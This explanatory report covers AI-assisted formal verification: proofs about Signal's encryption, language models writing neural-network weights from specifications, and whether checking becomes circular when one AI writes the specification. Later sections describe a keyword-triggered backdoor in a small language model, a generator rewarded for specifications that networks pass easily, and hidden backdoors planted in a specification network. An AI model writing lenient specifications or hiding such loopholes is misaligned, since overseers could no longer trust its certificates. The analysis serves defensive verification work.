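Machine proof-writing has advanced much faster than modelling of the physical world. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had verified core parts of the encryption used by the messaging app Signal. The agents worked on the compiled program, the instructions a processor runs, so the proof doesn't depend on the compiler translating the source code correctly.

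Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AlphaProof Code, a system of agents, first defined in Lean how the processor's instructions, memory and operating system behave. These definitions served as the world model. The agents and researchers then wrote specifications for the encryption and produced about 1.2 million lines of Lean to check the reasoning behind the protocol. Another 5.3 million lines connected the individual instructions to the definitions in the world model.

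The specifications are close to level 5 on the 2024 scale. A Punjabi-language report on the project by ETV Bharat (2026) says that researchers and AI models turned Signal's security goals into formal statements and human experts reviewed every one. The researchers also put two bugs that had already been fixed back into separate copies of the code. The system proved both faulty versions insecure, which is good evidence that the specifications weren't empty.

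The project took four weeks, whereas expert teams usually need years for such work. But the agents still marked 1% of the codebase for human review, which is about 53,000 lines if the percentage refers to the 5.3 million.

The proof covers only parts of the Signal protocol, not the whole app. Earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation made the analysis faster (UA.News, *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*). Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind said there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all software (The Indian Express, *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*).

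Cryptographic libraries are also on Galois's short list of systems that people can specify well. Cryptographers have spent decades defining what it means for a message to stay secret, and the agents could build on those definitions. Galois expects easier proofs to lead to the rapid verification of every compiler and microkernel, after which a lack of specifications will limit further verification. The Signal result supports the prediction that easier proofs will speed up verification.

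## Language models that write the network from its specification

The Signal specifications helped people check software that already existed. In November 2026, several groups reported that a language model can also write a neural network that meets a given specification, without training the network on data. This is a concrete case of the circularity worry, because the same system receives the specification and builds the network.

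### Weight-space programming

Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab introduced the term "weight-space programming" in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026). According to Ahmed's summary in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), they define it as a general-purpose language model reading and writing a network's weights directly, guided by a description in ordinary language, without any training algorithm.

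Their best-known example is a network that plays a version of Breakout, an old computer game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. The language model GPT-6 Astra wrote all 20,486 of the network's weights in a single reply, without running any code. The network scored 517, while a network of the same shape scored 25 after 500 million training steps.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. They think the trained network was a weak comparison, since another team's well-tuned training reached about 680 on the same game, though perhaps with different scoring. To test whether Astra was just reproducing a memorized network, they also asked it to write networks for two versions of the game that exist nowhere else, one with left and right swapped and one upside down.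 The new networks averaged 515 on both, while Astra's network for the standard game scored almost nothing on them.

The written network amounts to a small program with only 815 nonzero weights. Its first layer computes where the ball will land, its second moves the paddle there, and it ignores the bricks. Goworek and colleagues asked two language models to translate the weights back into Python without running the network, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Language models could write good strategies for these games as ordinary code about one generation before they could write them as weights, and the code still scores higher.

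They also tested handwritten digit recognition, a task for which nobody has such a program. Astra's networks got 50% right on average. Comparing each picture with the average image of each digit gets 82%, and training a network of the same shape gets 97%. This result supports Xie and colleagues' argument about stop signs, because the language model could build the network only where it could also have written the program.

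### A rule written as weights

The two-unit network from the background section is already an example of the technique. For whole numbers, max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) is 1 if x is at least 1 and 0 otherwise, so it acts as a switch, and changing the constants moves the threshold. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, explains how to combine such switches into rules. (This is Dennis Gross, not the Gross who worked on compact proofs.) Take the rule "if x is at least 3 and y is at least 2, choose action A":

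```
a     =  max(0, x − 2) − max(0, x − 3)      1 if x ≥ 3, otherwise 0
b     =  max(0, y − 1) − max(0, y − 2)      1 if y ≥ 2, otherwise 0
both  =  max(0, a + b − 1)                  1 if a and b are both 1
score for A  =  100 × both
```

With x = 5 and y = 2, a is 3 − 2 = 1 and b is 1 − 0 = 1, so A scores 100. With y = 1, b is 0 and A scores 0. The rule needs five ReLU units, and a person can check it by hand. It works only because the inputs are whole numbers. If x were 2.5, a would be 0.5 instead of 0 or 1.

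### A taxi and a model checker

Gross had language models write policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each state, and checked them with Storm, a probabilistic model checker. The language model receives a formal model of the environment, a formal requirement, a short description and the shape of the network. It outputs the numerical value of every weight, along with 5 to 20 sample states and the intended action for each. A program runs the network on those states to check that it chooses the intended actions. Storm then computes the probability that the requirement holds.

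For this check, a program runs the network in every state that can occur from the starting state and records where the chosen action may lead. Storm then analyzes the resulting map of states and probabilities, which requires no reasoning about ReLU units. The difficulty therefore depends mainly on the number of states, which was at most 16,496.

There were three environments:

- Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses slippery ice on a 4 × 4 grid and must avoid four holes. Even the best policy reaches the goal with a probability of only 0.822.
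- Transporter, where a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid completes two jobs and has to refuel on the way.
- Stock Market, where a trader tries to turn a capital of 5 into 50.

Two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, each tried every environment three times, for a total of 18 runs. All 18 networks reached the highest possible probability before the language models saw any of Storm's results. Two of DeepSeek's taxi networks did so despite choosing a best action in only 39% of the states, because their mistakes were in states that didn't matter to a taxi starting at the usual place.

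Gross then gave the six taxi networks a third job without changing them. Four completed all three jobs with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. Checking the two-job requirement could not have revealed this difference, because that requirement does not cover what happens after the second job.

A further experiment added a safety requirement, so that the taxi wouldn't strand a passenger:

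```
with probability 1:
    not (passenger on board  ∧  fuel < 4)   until   jobs done = 2
```

All six runs ended with a network that satisfied the requirement. In one run, the first network met the requirement but chose a best action in only 37.9% of the states. Given lists of the network's mistakes, the language model raised this to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell from 1 to 0. Accuracy counts every state equally, but one bad choice on the taxi's actual route can violate the requirement. After one round of feedback from Storm, the language model restored the probability to 1.

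In these experiments the language model wrote neither the requirement nor the model of the environment, so it could not make a bad policy pass by changing either one. But to produce the lists of mistakes, Storm had also computed the best actions for every state. Those actions already give a good policy, so a language model isn't needed to find one.

Writing weights as text also has a practical limit. Of the 95 answers, 40 had the wrong shape, nearly always because the language model wrote a few rows too many or too few, even though the taxi networks have only about 1,600 weights.

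### Twelve exact networks

The language models in *Spec2Weights* avoid the counting problem by writing a short Python program that sets the weights. The team's main question was whether one can prove that such a network is exact, meaning that it gives the right output for every input in a stated set when run in the computer's actual arithmetic.

They examined 15 networks and certified 12 as exact. A thirteenth, for income tax, has a proved maximum error. The last two, which decode a noisy signal and detect motion, do tasks with no exact answer, so the team compared them with the best possible statistical method and found them about as good. Some of the certified networks are:

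| Network | Weights | Inputs covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic unit | 8,840 | all 327,680 | exact |
| Day of the week | 19,207 | every date from 1600 to 2399 | exact after one fix |
| Card-number checksum | 31,298 | all 10¹⁶ numbers of 16 digits | exact |
| Sudoku checker | 177,878 | all 9⁸¹ filled grids | exact |
| Is the white king in check? | 194,618 | all boards that meet a few basic rules | exact |
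| Shortest paths | 177 | graphs of any size, edge lengths 1 to 5 | exact up to a distance of 4,096 |
| US income tax for 2024 | 161 | incomes up to $2 million | within $1.90 |

For the arithmetic unit, a program tries every input. That wouldn't work for card numbers, since checking 10¹⁶ of them at a billion per second would take almost four months. The team's program instead reads a number one digit at a time and keeps only the running totals in the hidden units and the one required by the checksum rule. Many different opening sequences of digits lead to the same totals, so only 145 combinations remain at the end. Checking them all takes a tenth of a second.

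None of the certificates took much more than a minute to compute. They were quick to compute because the written weights are mostly small whole numbers and few units are active. In a trained network with thousands of irregular weights, two different beginnings would hardly ever give exactly the same totals, so this shortcut would be useless.

### Whole numbers up to 2²⁴

These proofs use exact arithmetic, so they need a further argument to cover the network as a computer runs it. Szász and colleagues showed that rounding can invalidate proofs about trained networks. The team's theorem gives a condition under which no rounding happens.

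A 32-bit floating-point number (float32) has 24 binary digits of precision. It can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but it can't hold 16,777,217. Once numbers pass that limit, the order of the additions matters:

```
(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216  =  0       rounding removes the 1
(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1  =  1
```

The theorem uses the sum of the absolute values of all the terms a unit adds up, including its bias. If the terms are whole numbers and this sum is at most 2²⁴ for every unit and every input, no partial sum can exceed 2²⁴ in absolute value. The computer then never has to round, whatever order it adds the terms in, so the network it runs is identical to the one in the proof. The example doesn't meet this condition because its sum is 33,554,433, which is more than 2²⁴. The theorem also covers multiples of a half, a quarter or a smaller binary fraction, if the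 sum is counted in those units.

The largest total in the checksum network is 44,405, far below the limit. A typical trained weight needs so many binary digits that it is a whole number only when counted in very small units, and totals counted in those units would be enormous. The theorem also does not hold on hardware that switches to 16-bit numbers to save time.

Two of the written networks use weights such as 0.01, which has no exact binary form, so the team bounded the rounding error instead. The network that reads Roman numerals can be off by at most 0.0088, which is harmless because its answer only has to be right to the nearest whole number.

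### A shortest-path network that stops at 4,096

The shortest-path network has only 11 weights that aren't zero, so it is possible to follow all of it. Each place on a map keeps a number c, which measures how close it is to the start. The starting place has c = 4,096 and every other place has c = 0. In each round, every place updates its number:

```
m      =  the largest value of  (neighbour's c  −  length of the road to it)
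new c  =  max(0, c) + max(0, m − c)
```

If m is larger than c, the last term adds the difference and the result is m. Otherwise it adds nothing, so the new c is always the larger of the two. Suppose a road of length 2 joins the start S to A, a road of length 1 joins A to B, and a direct road of length 5 joins S to B:

| Round | S | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4,096 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 4,094 | 4,091 |
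| 2 | 4,096 | 4,094 | 4,093 |

The network outputs 4,096 − c, which gives distances of 0, 2 and 3. The first round computes the distance to B along the direct road, and the second replaces it with the shorter distance through A.

To certify this, a program compares the update with max(c, m) for all of the roughly 17 million pairs of values that can occur. A short induction over the rounds then extends the result to maps of any size, provided the network runs for enough rounds. The same proof shows that the network wrongly reports every distance above 4,096 as exactly 4,096, because c never falls below 0.

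The team had written in its lab notebook that this network was exact at all sizes, and the network had passed every test on maps of up to 200 places. Those tests could not have exposed the fault, because with roads no longer than 5, two places on a 200-place map can be at most 995 apart. The team predicted correctly from the proof that on a long chain of roads of length 5, the first error would come at the 820th road, where the distance reaches 4,100.

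The network gives no warning when it exceeds its limit. The team suggests treating an output of 4,096 as a warning, and says every certified network should come with a statement of such limits.

### Thirty new specifications

A language model might have seen card checksums or Sudoku checkers many times, so the team also made 30 new specifications by putting random numbers into familiar kinds of rules. The team gave each one to a fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5, which was allowed to use Python to calculate weights from the specification but not to run the network. Its first submission was final.

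The team certified 25 of the 30 networks as exact. The other five compute invented tax schedules. In one fixed way of running them, their errors were at most $0.11 at every whole-dollar income, within the $1 that the rules allowed, but none was exact to the cent. A smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, did the same tasks twice, the second time with more room to think and the chance to fix programs that crashed:

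| Networks that passed | Claude Opus 5.5 | Qwen, basic | Qwen, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing tables | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Check digits | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Tax schedules | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Calendars | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Having the specification can be a big advantage over learning from examples. When the team trained networks of the same shape on card numbers, the networks still did no better than chance after 10 million examples. A checksum gives a learner almost nothing to start from, because if one digit of a random number is hidden, the chance that the number is valid is exactly 1 in 10, whatever the other digits are. But trained networks did learn to check Sudoku grids perfectly, and the team withdrew an earlier claim that they couldn't.

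### Faults that random tests missed

The team also measured how much a proof adds to ordinary testing. They took four of the exact networks and made 200 faulty candidates from each by changing a single weight, for example by setting it to zero or reversing its sign. The certificates showed that 567 of the 800 changes really made the network wrong somewhere. Testing each of these on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of them, or 7.4%:

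| Network | Faulty variants | Missed by random tests |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic unit | 186 | 0 |
| Day of the week | 172 | 1 |
| Routing table | 158 | 29 |
| Card-number checksum | 51 | 12 |

Testing was as good as proof for the arithmetic unit, but random tests are poor at finding faults that affect few inputs. A routing rule that depends on the first 20 binary digits of an address applies to about one address in a million, so 20,000 random addresses have only a 2% chance of including one that the rule covers.

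### Who wrote the tasks and the checks

A certificate compares the network with a specification, so it matters who wrote the specification and the program that scores the network against it. *Spec2Weights* reports that an "author session" wrote the generator of the 30 tasks, the prompt, the scoring program and a set of reference solutions. That session used a model from the same family as the sessions that wrote the networks, and a person directed the research. The file times span only seven minutes, with the specifications and prompts at 14:08, the scoring program at 14:09 and the networks between 14:12 and 14:15.

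So the writers and the judge were not fully independent. The random numbers prevent a writer from remembering the answer, and a certificate doesn't depend on the writer's claims. But a shared misreading would go unnoticed, as it could with VeriSpecGen. For example, if a leap-year rule were ambiguous, two sessions of the same model might well interpret it the same way, one in the scoring program and the other in the network. The reference solutions wouldn't reveal the misreading, because the author session wrote them too.

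Qwen, which comes from a different developer, passed 19 of the 20 routing and check-digit tasks. This helps confirm that the scoring program applies those specifications correctly, because a second model family interpreted them the same way. There is hardly any such confirmation for the calendar tasks. Qwen's failures on them aren't evidence that the scoring program is wrong either, because Qwen reached its reasoning limit in every one of those sessions.

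The original 15 tasks are more reliable, because most of their rules exist independently of any language model. The team tested the chess network on about 100,000 legal positions with an established chess library and found no errors.

The lab notebook records two cases of numbers written from memory, which show what kind of error a certificate can catch. The day-of-week network contained a 4 where there should have been a 5, so every date came out one day wrong and the check failed completely. The tax thresholds were part of the specification, so if one had been wrong, the team could have certified a network that computed the wrong tax. Someone had to compare the thresholds with the tax authority's announcement, and they were correct. The paper warns that its method certifies a network for an outdated tax schedule as readily as for a correct one.

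### Small networks with exact rules

The largest certified network has fewer than 200,000 weights, and a 7-billion-parameter model is about 36,000 times larger. None of the certified networks is a transformer, and each does a task with an exact rule. All the papers are preprints from the same month, so few outsiders have had time to check them.

Language models are much worse at repairing a trained network than at writing one from scratch. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested five of them on 42 tasks, each with a maximum score of 1. The two best scored 0.83 and 0.86 for writing networks, but 0.40 and 0.57 for repairing them. When the network to be repaired was itself a language model, none of the five came close to a repair found by training. They were also bad at recognising when a repair was impossible.

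The same two language models did better at reading networks, for which Marasini and colleagues scored them 0.74 and 0.93, but other tests have found serious misreadings. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers. It mistook one of them for an animal classifier, though that network sorts satellite photographs with over 99% accuracy. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra two small language models, one of which they had secretly trained to produce gibberish after a certain keyword. When they had poisoned that model throughout its training, Astra identified it in all ten runs but never found the keyword or described the fault. A specification based on such readings would be unreliable even for small networks.

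*Spec2Weights* concedes that, for a stand-alone rule, the program itself is simpler than a network. It suggests using written networks for chips that can run only networks, for larger models that mix exact parts with learned ones, and for testing interpretability methods on a network whose workings people already know.

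## Does a system that writes the specification make the check circular?

In *Spec2Weights*, one family of language models wrote the invented tasks, the scoring program and most of the networks. That looks circular, and there is a general argument that any such arrangement must be. With G for the system that generates the specification, it goes like this:

1. People can't write the specification for a very large network. They have no definition of a stop sign in pixels, or of a dangerous answer in text, and trying harder hasn't produced one.
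2. So another system, G, has to write it. Only a system that has learned such concepts from data can supply them.
3. To write it, G must be able to tell correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour. Otherwise its specification is a guess.
4. A system with that ability could have built the network. It could try outputs until one passed, or label the data for training.
5. So G needs checking as much as the network does. If a system H checks G, the same argument applies to H, and so on without end.

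Every step is true of some tasks, but the argument works only where they all hold for the same task.

### A rule about loans

The argument assumes that G specifies the whole task. To write a partial specification, it needs to know much less. Take a network that scores loan applicants:

```
for all applicants a and b who differ only in income:
    if income(a) ≥ income(b)  then  score(a) ≥ score(b)
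```

Suppose applicants differ only by income band, and there are ten bands and ten possible scores. There are ten billion ways to give each band a score, and 92,378 of them satisfy the rule. The rule therefore excludes more than 99.999% of possible scorers, but it doesn't help choose among the rest, which include one that gives everybody the lowest score. A good choice depends on who is likely to repay, and whoever writes the rule doesn't need to know that.

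However, a proof of this rule doesn't establish much. G could add more rules to strengthen the guarantee, but to write rules that only good scorers satisfy, it would have to learn about repayment, and the circularity argument would then apply. How far the argument applies depends on how much of the task the specification determines.

### Factoring 8,633

Even a complete specification can be nearly useless for building anything. One example is the task of finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. The answer is 89 × 97, which takes one multiplication to check. Finding it by dividing by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) takes 24 attempts.

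Checking an answer can be far easier than finding one. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in well under a second, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. G could specify this task perfectly, but it "could have built" a solver only in the sense that it could try every candidate, which would take longer than the age of the universe. The difference is smaller for power grids, where it is easier to check that a plan respects the limits on every line than to find a low-cost plan that does.

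Other tasks have no such gap. The tax rules in *Spec2Weights* were already a procedure for computing the tax. Judging whether an answer would help someone build a weapon may take about as much knowledge of chemistry as writing the answer. For that task, G would probably have to be about as capable as the model it checks. This is unfortunate, because it is the kind of property people most want to verify.

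A check can still be useful when the checker could have done the job itself. A doctor who gives a second opinion could have treated the patient herself, and second opinions catch mistakes. A check becomes circular when the checker makes the same mistakes as whatever it checks, which can happen whether or not the checker could have done the job.

### A wrong proof and a wrong specification

G might supply proofs as well as specifications, and the two need very different amounts of checking. Suppose it supplies this proof:

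```
1.  x ≥ 3                     given
2.  if x ≥ 3 then y ≥ 2       given
3.  y ≥ 2                     from lines 1 and 2
```

Before accepting line 3, a proof checker confirms that line 2 has the form "if P then Q", that line 1 is P and that line 3 is Q. This only involves comparing symbols. If line 3 were y ≥ 4, the comparison would fail, whether the proof came from a mathematician, a language model or a random number generator.

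Proof checkers can be very small. In the proof assistant HOL Light, every theorem has to pass through a core of about 400 lines of code, which one person can read. Rocq has a much larger core, and *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues, 2020) reported that about one critical bug a year had been found in it. A proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger such a bug, but a system that searches for anything the checker will accept might find one. People can reduce this risk by also running the proof through an independently written checker, which is possible for Lean.

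Who checks the checker? Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, used it in 2006 to verify a close model of its own core. He had to add an extra axiom for this, because Gödel proved that no consistent system of this kind can establish its own consistency. For proofs, then, the regress stops at a short program that people have read, along with the compiler and the hardware that run it. (Most network verifiers don't yet produce proofs that such a program could check.)

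Now suppose people wanted y to be at least 5, but G wrote y ≥ 2 as the specification. The proof above is still valid, and no proof checker can find the mistake because the number 5 isn't in any of the files. Adding it would create another formal specification, and people could also ask whether that one matched what they wanted. Dalrymple and colleagues treat this gap between what people specify and what they intend as one of the central problems of AI safety.

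Formal tools can detect some flaws in a specification. They can show that two clauses contradict each other, that every possible network would pass, or that the specification accepts an example it should reject. But a person or another model has to supply that example and decide that it should be rejected, and that decision may also be wrong.

### Twenty-seven programs for one radar problem

One way to check a specification is to get another from a separate source and compare them. A calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues for redundant components shows the appeal. If each of two components fails at most once in n uses, and they fail independently, both fail together at most once in n² uses. For example, if each fails once in 1,000 uses, both would fail together once in a million.

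Knight and Leveson published the classic test of this assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They studied a method in which several people write the same program separately and the majority output is used. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The decision depends on 15 conditions, many of them geometric. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already undergone several million tests.

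Six of the versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight versions failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were ordinary. Three points lie on a line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson didn't think any of the shared faults came from unclear requirements. One explanation they considered was that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They also warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing some of them of misdescribing it.

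In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They used 69 combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced an expected 115.

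The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the one through all three has a radius of 13. Programs from different agents often failed on exactly the same inputs, as happened in 87 of the 158 pairs in which both programs had failed at least once.

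Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, more than half of the single-program failures came from one very bad program that two others could easily outvote, and voting can't correct an error that most of the group shares.

A larger study supports this. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs raised the average chance of a fully correct result from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs in a group came from one model, that share was below 30%.

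### If each side misreads 5% of the requirements

Suppose one system builds a network and another writes its specification, both from the same English requirements, and each misreads 5% of them. If the builder misreads a requirement and the specification states it correctly, a verifier can expose the error. If the specification contains the same misreading, the network passes. For 10,000 requirements, the number of errors that pass depends on how often the specification repeats the builder's misreading:

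| Specification repeats the builder's misreading | Errors that pass unnoticed | Share of all requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time (independent) | at most 25 | 0.25% |
| 20% of the time | 100 | 1% |
| 60% of the time | 300 | 3% |
| Always | 500 | 5% |

The first row is marked "at most" because two independent misreadings may differ and so conflict with each other. At 60%, twelve times as many errors pass as under independence.

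The 60% is only an illustration, as nobody has measured this rate for specifications. The nearest measurements come from multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. This is not the rate in the table, because it excludes cases in which only one model was wrong. More worryingly, accurate models had more errors in common than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but be worse at catching each other's.

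A legal benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found even more agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions the majority was wrong but another model had the right answer. A person who looked into every disagreement could have caught those errors.

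Engineers have used pairs of programs in this way for decades. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red whenever its two programs gave different results. They also mention a project in which people wrote two separate formal specifications and checked mathematically that the two specifications agreed before going further. In another project, one person wrote all the specifications in three different languages, so Knight and Leveson called their independence "syntactic only". Asking one language model for the same specification in both Lean and ACSL has the same weakness.

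Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that life-critical software must be so reliable that no experiment can justify assuming failures are independent. Shared failures may be too rare to observe in a realistic number of tests but still too common to accept.

### Thompson's compiler

Programmers faced a similar regress with compilers, the programs that turn readable source code into instructions for a processor. A compiler is usually written in the language it compiles, so people need a compiler to build it. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how to exploit this:

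1. Change the compiler's source code so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a second password known to the attacker.
2. Change it again so that whenever it compiles its own source code, it puts both changes back.
3. Compile this source once, install the result as the official compiler, and delete both changes from the source.

From then on, anyone who reads the source code of the login program or the compiler will find nothing wrong, but every new copy of the compiler will contain both changes. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Specifications could have the same problem. If G helps to train and test its own successor, a fault in G might persist even though nobody can find it in the documents they inspect.

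Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test that uses a second compiler from another source. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code and T the second compiler. In the simplest case, in which compiling s with A produces A again, the test is:

```
B  =  the result of compiling s with T
C  =  the result of compiling s with B
check that C is identical to A, bit for bit
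```

T translates differently from A, so B's instructions will normally differ from A's. But if A does what s describes, as B does, the two must produce the same output when they compile s. A's output is A itself, so B's output, C, should match A. If A contains Thompson's changes, C won't match A, because B never had those changes.

T can be slow, and it can even contain a back door, as long as the back door doesn't affect this test. An attacker would have to sabotage both compilers, and the defender can choose T after the attack. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used, and one that had been deliberately corrupted.

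Evron (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a mailing-list thread about the dissertation, pointed out that the chain of trust continues beyond the compiler until people take something on blind faith. He is right, but it matters what they have to trust. Wheeler, in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, says diverse double-compiling shows that the source code matches the program people run, but not that the source code is harmless. In 2016, for example, people discovered that a Microsoft compiler was quietly adding code for collecting usage data to the programs it compiled, which this test wouldn't normally detect. Someone still has to read the source code, but programmers know how to do that, whereas reading a large compiler's machine code is impractical.

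Wheeler's test also needs less independence than voting does, because two programmers can easily make the same mistake about circles but are very unlikely to write the same back door by accident. A second generator from another developer should therefore protect better against a fault planted in G than against a misreading that both systems are prone to.

Two faithful specifications can use quite different formulas, so they can't be compared bit for bit. A solver has to search for a case on which they disagree, like the DNA order that one rule accepted and the other rejected. If it proves that no such case exists, the two specifications mean the same thing, but that may still not be what people wanted.

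### A generator with a reason to be lenient

The misreadings in the calculation above were accidental. But if a developer trained G by rewarding it whenever a network passed verification, training would favour specifications that are easy to satisfy, even if nobody intended this. A company that needs a certificate for its product would also have a reason to prefer a lenient generator.

Wang and colleagues measured errors, not deliberate leniency, but their experiments show where a lenient specification would be most likely to let a faulty program pass. With specifications from GPT-5.4-mini, 29 of the 72 faulty programs without branches or loops passed verification (40%), compared with only 4 of the 307 faulty programs with nested loops. This doesn't show that the specifications for complicated programs were better, because none of the 172 correct programs with nested loops passed either.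 For 109 of those 172, a syntax error in the specification kept Frama-C from attempting a proof, and it didn't complete one for any of the other 63. As language models make fewer syntax errors and provers improve, such failures will probably block fewer faulty programs by accident, so faithful specifications will matter more.

How much a human auditor can detect depends on where the leniency is. Here are some ways to weaken the loan rule, with scores from 1 to 10:

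| Change | Effect | How an auditor could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the rule only to incomes above 50,000 and below 40,000 | It covers nobody | A solver reports that no applicant qualifies |
| Require only score(a) ≥ score(b) − 9 | Every scorer passes | A solver proves the rule without looking at a network |
| Require only score(a) ≥ score(b) − 1 | Small reversals pass | A reader sees the 1 and has to judge whether it is acceptable |
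| Exclude incomes below 20,000 | The poorest applicants lose protection | A reader sees the limit and asks why it is there |
| Omit a separate rule about the applicant's sex | Discrimination passes | Nothing in the text reveals it, so the auditor needs a list of requirements from someone else |

Auditors can also build networks known to be bad and check whether the specification rejects them, much as the DeepMind team put old bugs back into copies of Signal's code. They should choose these networks after G has delivered its specification, so that G can't be tuned to them. If a loophole lets through 5% of such networks, testing 60 of them will reveal it with a probability of about 95%. If it lets through one in a million, the same test will almost certainly miss it.

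Auditing is hardest when part of the specification is itself a neural network, as in the rule about stop signs. A reader sees only "g(x) = yes" and can't tell from g's weights which signs it ignores. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work showing that a model can be given a back door that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. A lenient generator could put a loophole in g, where neither reading nor ordinary testing is likely to find it. Anyone with reason to distrust the generator should therefore insist on a specification they can read in full, even if it covers less.
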